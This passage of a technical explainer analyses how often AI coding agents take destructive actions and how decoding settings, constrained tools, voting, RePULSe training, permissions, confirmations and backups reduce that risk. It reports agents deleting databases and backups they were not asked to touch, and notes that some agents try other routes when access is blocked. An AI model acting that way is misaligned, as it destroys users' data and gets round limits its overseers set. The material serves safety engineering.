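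Deletions are only part of these rates. Even if none of Astra's 34 flags involved a deletion, 54,218 tasks would put an upper bound of about one in 18,000 per final turn on the rate of deletions. OpenAI measured destructive actions directly in a separate test with deliberately confusing office tasks. It reports rates of 2.9% for Sol and 0.0% for Astra when the agents weren't given the instructions on when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI gives no number of runs next to these percentages, so the 3/n rule can't be used to calculate a bound for Astra. A rate of almost one in 2,000 would still round to 0.0%.

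OpenAI doesn't give the temperature or top-p setting for any of these simulated coding rates. Astra and Sol ran in the same software that Codex users have, so the settings may have been the usual ones, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this. Knowing the temperature would not be enough to convert the 0.063% rate to another setting, because the published rate doesn't show whether the risk is spread across many starting points or concentrated in a few. Sampling 20 more answers from each flagged starting point, at most 2,140 answers in all, would largely distinguish the two cases.

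## Which decoding controls exist and what can lower the risk

Developers who build agents on the newest Claude and GPT models mostly can't set the temperature. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, controls every sampling setting because the sampler runs on their own machine.

| Models | Temperature, top-p and top-k |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models | Any value except the default causes an error |
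| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Developers should leave them out, and some values cause an error |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No temperature or top-p |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Temperature and top-p only with reasoning switched off |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | The service accepts all three and ignores them |
| Open-weight models on one's own server | All available |

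In its migration guide for Opus models, Anthropic recommends steering the model through the prompt instead, and says that a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on the older models either. It gives the same advice for its two newest models in the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists the exact limits for an earlier version: temperature must be 1.0 or unset, top-p must be at least 0.99 and below 1, and top-k is unavailable.

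A top-p of 0.99 removes a destructive token with a probability of 0.0001 when one harmless token has the other 0.9999. According to its *Release Notes*, Anthropic lowered its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 in May 2025, partly to "decrease tool errors". If a similar default still applies, it already blocks most accidents that depend on one very unlikely token. It would not block a deletion that takes three token choices with a probability of 4.6% each, even though their combined probability is also about 0.0001.

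OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests whenever the model reasons, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always do. The smaller models can run without reasoning, so developers can use the settings again, but the agent is probably weaker. Developers also have to stop requesting token probabilities when reasoning is on, so an outside tester can't use them to recompute a failure rate for another temperature.

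Google's change is the easiest to miss. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* has sample code for Gemini 3.5 Flash that sets temperature to 0, top-p to 0.95 and top-k to 20. In October 2026 Google replaced that model with Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores all three settings, according to a post by the software developer Vincent Schmalbach. If a developer copies the code and updates the model's name, the request still works, but the settings have no effect. Google lists the API changes for Gemini 4 Argon, released the same month, in a separate guide, which operators should check before relying on any of these settings.

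### When a temperature setting stops working

An operator who gets an error learns that the setting is gone. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models, instead drops the three settings for Claude Opus 4.7, so the request succeeds and the operator gets no error.

Suppose the company with 1,000 runs a day chose T = 0.7 as a safeguard against a single very unlikely token. If the service ignores the setting and samples at T = 1, a model with the same probabilities would take about 20 destructive actions a day instead of one every two or three days, even though the company's own code hasn't changed.

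A simple way to check whether the temperature setting has an effect is to ask for something with many good answers, such as the name of a city, 50 times at temperature zero and 50 times with no temperature set. If the answers vary equally in both sets, the setting probably has no effect. A few differences at temperature zero are normal because of rounding.

Losing the setting does no harm when most of the risk comes from states like the one in case B, because greedy decoding would have made those deletions more frequent.

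The main setting that remains is effort, which controls how much the model reasons and works. Effort has no equivalent of the odds rule, so nobody can calculate how it changes the chance of a one-in-ten-thousand action. Lower effort may still help prevent unrequested cleanups. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 does only what the user asked at low and medium effort, but warns of shallow reasoning on harder tasks. For narrow tasks with Opus 5, Anthropic advises developers to state the task's limits explicitly.

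### Cooling only the command

An operator who controls the sampler could leave the reasoning at T = 1, where loops are rarer, and lower the temperature only for the tokens of a tool call. This works well if the accident happens in the command itself, because at T = 0.5 a token with a one-in-10,000 chance is almost never sampled.

Lowering the temperature of the command to T = 0.5 doesn't help when an agent mistakes an old database for a leftover. The agent makes that mistake in its reasoning with probability 0.000105, and then issues the delete command 95% of the time. The lower temperature raises the 95% to 99.7%, so the total chance of deletion rises slightly, from 1.00 to 1.05 in 10,000. If each kind of accident accounts for half of an agent's risk, about 0.52 in 10,000 remains.

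In case B's dangerous state, where deletion already ranks first, cooling the command makes it more likely still.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding limits the model's output to text that a rule permits. At each step, the software works out which tokens could still lead to permitted text and sets the probability of all others to zero. Unlike top-p, it can exclude the most probable token.

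A rule against `rm` doesn't block other commands that delete files. In the earlier state, the model gives 40% to a harmless `python` script, 30% to `rm` and 30% to `find`, and both `rm` and `find` would delete the folder. Banning `rm` raises `find` to 43%, so the chance of deletion falls only from 60% to 43%. A longer list of banned commands would do better, but someone has to think of every other way to delete the folder, including a single line in a script.

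Listing what the agent may do is safer than listing what it may not. A developer can replace the general command line with a few narrow tools, one of which deletes only from a fixed list of scratch folders. Anthropic offers strict tool use, which makes each call match the developer's format. A developer can also switch off tool calls for a turn, such as while the agent plans. Even if the model assigns a 95% probability to a deletion that these limits rule out, it can't produce a call that carries it out. But an agent without a command line can't do much of the work people want from a coding agent, and a valid call can still name the wrong folder from the list.

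Fable 5.2 rejects requests that force a particular tool call, so a developer can't use that setting to make the agent list a folder's contents before deleting it. The developer can instead ask for this in the prompt, or program the delete tool to block deletion until the agent has listed the contents.

### Voting among three samples

Majority voting needs no access to the sampler. The software restarts the model three times from the same state, holds back the tool calls, and carries out the action that at least two of the samples chose. If each sample has a probability p of being destructive, the vote is destructive with probability

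3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.0001, this is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 33 million. For p = 0.6, it is 0.648, so voting raises the chance from 60% to about 65%.

| Destructive actions per 10,000 steps | One sample | Two of three agree | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.01% in every state | 1 | 0.0003 | Practically 0 |
| B: 60% in one state in 6,000 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| C: 40% in one state in 4,000 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.16 |

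The formula assumes that the three samples are independent once the state is fixed, so each sample has to include its own reasoning. A common way to break this assumption is to sample the reasoning once and only the command three times. If the reasoning contains the mistake about the old database, all three commands will probably delete it, and the chance of deletion stays at about one in 10,000.

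Using an average rate in the formula is also wrong. All three agents in the table have an average rate of one in 10,000, so the formula would predict one in 33 million after voting, but voting makes agent B delete something slightly more often. Its samples are independent within each state, but all the samples in a vote come from the same state, so a dangerous state raises the risk for all of them.

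The way the software counts votes can increase the risk further. The agent with the broken folder has a 30% chance of choosing to delete it and a 2% chance of choosing each of 35 repairs. At least two of three samples choose the deletion 21.6% of the time, while at least two choose the same repair only 4.1% of the time. If the software draws three new samples whenever there is no majority, the deletion is eventually chosen 84% of the time. Counting all non-destructive actions as one option would avoid this, but the software would then need to recognise which commands are destructive.

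Software could also require all three samples to agree before it deletes anything. This lowers the rate in all three cases (last column), but it also makes useful deletions fail more often. If the agent correctly chooses to delete something 90% of the time, the rule blocks that deletion 27% of the time. Both rules roughly triple the cost of each step that uses them.

### Training against rare bad outputs

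Training can lower the probability of a destructive action, which helps at every temperature. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. But training directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model happens to write it, so progress slows once that happens only about once in every 10,000 samples.

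Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, deal with this by searching for the bad answers. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to write them, then lowers the probability that the first model gives to what it finds. In simplified form, the first model minimises

−E_p[r(x)] + α · E_σ[log p(x)]

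Here p(x) is the probability that the model writes answer x, and r(x) is the answer's reward. The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, which raises the average reward. The second term averages log p(x) over answers drawn from a distribution σ that favours bad answers, so minimising it makes those answers less likely. α weights the second term, and α = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

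The distribution σ is proportional to p(x) · exp(−β · r(x)), and each training update treats it as fixed. Suppose a harmless answer has a reward of 5 and a probability of 0.9999, and a destructive one has a reward of −5 and a probability of 0.0001. With β = 1, the destructive answer has a probability of 69% under σ, so it appears in most training samples instead of one in 10,000.

Nobody can sample from σ directly, because that would require scoring every possible answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the second model to approximate σ and use importance weights to correct some of the remaining difference. They train it to produce as many kinds of bad answer as possible, since the method can't directly lower the probability of a kind that the second model never produces. They update both models together, so the search for bad answers adjusts as the first model improves.

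The first experiment was small enough to calculate the total probability of bad completions exactly. DistilGPT2, a very small language model, completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a completion counted as bad if it included a word from a list made up mostly of swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced the probability of bad completions quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

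Zhao and colleagues then trained two larger models, SmolLM-135M (with answers of up to 20 tokens) and Llama-3.2-1B (up to 100 tokens), on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. RePULSe needs about twice as many samples per update, so they gave it half as many updates to keep the comparison fair. It still gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad answers, at least when that rate was low, than either ordinary training or a version that looked for bad answers in samples from the model being trained. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with specially optimised prompts, though that test used only ten prompts.

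The experiments differed a lot from the case of a coding agent that does something destructive one time in 10,000. The models were tiny, the answers were short, and "bad" meant a score below a threshold from a reward model. The test covered 10,000 answers from each trained copy of Llama, which at that rate would contain one bad answer on average. The advantage also depended on training for long enough. While the models were still improving quickly, ordinary training with twice as many updates did better. Zhao and colleagues expect the search to get harder when the first model rarely misbehaves, as the coding agent does. The second model would also be dangerous if it leaked, because its training rewards harmful answers.

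RePULSe searches for rare answers to given prompts, so it suits spread risk. With concentrated risk, as in case B, the hard part is getting the dangerous state into the training data. The deletion comes up 60% of the time in that state, so ordinary reinforcement learning would find it within a few samples if the state were included. Zhao and colleagues see RePULSe as a complement to techniques that search for dangerous prompts.

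### OpenAI's tests of destructive actions

OpenAI has trained its models on some of these states. Its test with inserted user changes gives two scores. The first measures only whether the agent overwrites the changes. The second, a combined score, also requires the agent to complete the task, so an agent can't score well on it by refusing to change anything.

Without the cautious prompting that earlier models had, Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on overwriting alone, but OpenAI reports that it matched GPT-5.5 on the combined score. Training therefore worked about as well as the cautious prompt had, and a developer can't remove it by accident. The smaller Terra and Luna did worse than the larger models on complex tasks, so an operator who picks them to save money may lose some protection.

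The result didn't hold for every kind of deletion. The July deletions that OpenAI investigated mostly involved a reused `$HOME` variable rather than a user's edits. One would expect this if training mainly fixes behavior in states that resemble those in the training data.

Astra, the next flagship, did much better than Sol in both the test with confusing office tasks and the simulated coding sessions. OpenAI concludes that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. More training against destructive actions is a plausible reason, but the models differ in many ways, and these comparisons can't isolate the effect of that training.

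### Permissions, confirmations and backups

The remaining measures act after the model has chosen a command. They lower h(s), the chance that the command gets through, or the damage it does when it succeeds. They work the same way at any temperature, whether the risk is spread out or concentrated.

Limited permissions are the most reliable of these measures. An agent whose database login can only read can't empty a table, whatever the model writes. It also can't make legitimate deletions, so a person has to do them or grant temporary access. Operators then tend to grant too much access, as with the full access mode in the July deletions. Permissions also have to cover every route to the data, since some agents try another route when blocked.

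A confirmation step keeps the agent's abilities but takes people's time. Suppose a company's agents attempt 20 destructive actions a day across 1,000 runs, and each run also includes five harmless deletions. Someone has to review 5,020 requests to find the 20 bad ones, which takes about 14 hours a day at ten seconds each. If the reviewer catches nine in ten, two destructive actions a day get through, but a person who has just approved 250 harmless requests in a row may well approve the next one without reading it. Asking only about files outside the project folder, or about live databases, would considerably reduce the number of requests.

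It matters whether the model or separate software decides when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI trains its models to follow a confirmation policy that OpenAI or the developer writes into the instructions. This makes the policy easy to change, but the model still has to identify when it applies. In the July deletions, the model was apparently trying to delete a temporary directory, so it might never have applied a rule about asking before destructive actions. Software that checks the actual path doesn't depend on the model identifying the target correctly.

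Developers also try to reduce confirmation requests because they slow agents down. OpenAI's guide for GPT-6 says that Astra asks more questions than earlier models and provides prompts to make it more independent. One tells the model to proceed on its own except with steps that are "clearly destructive or irreversible". Another tells it not to add approval steps for hypothetical risks. A developer who copies only the second prompt loses some of the caution in the first.

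Backups can reduce a destructive action to an inconvenience, though they don't prevent it. Joey Kudish got his files back this way. PocketOS couldn't do this at first because the agent had deleted the backups along with the database. Backups need to be in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't access, and someone has to test occasionally that they can be restored. The company also has to pay for the storage and protect a second set of customer records. After a deletion, it still loses any changes made since the last backup, which average half an hour of work if backups are hourly, and the service is down until the data is restored.
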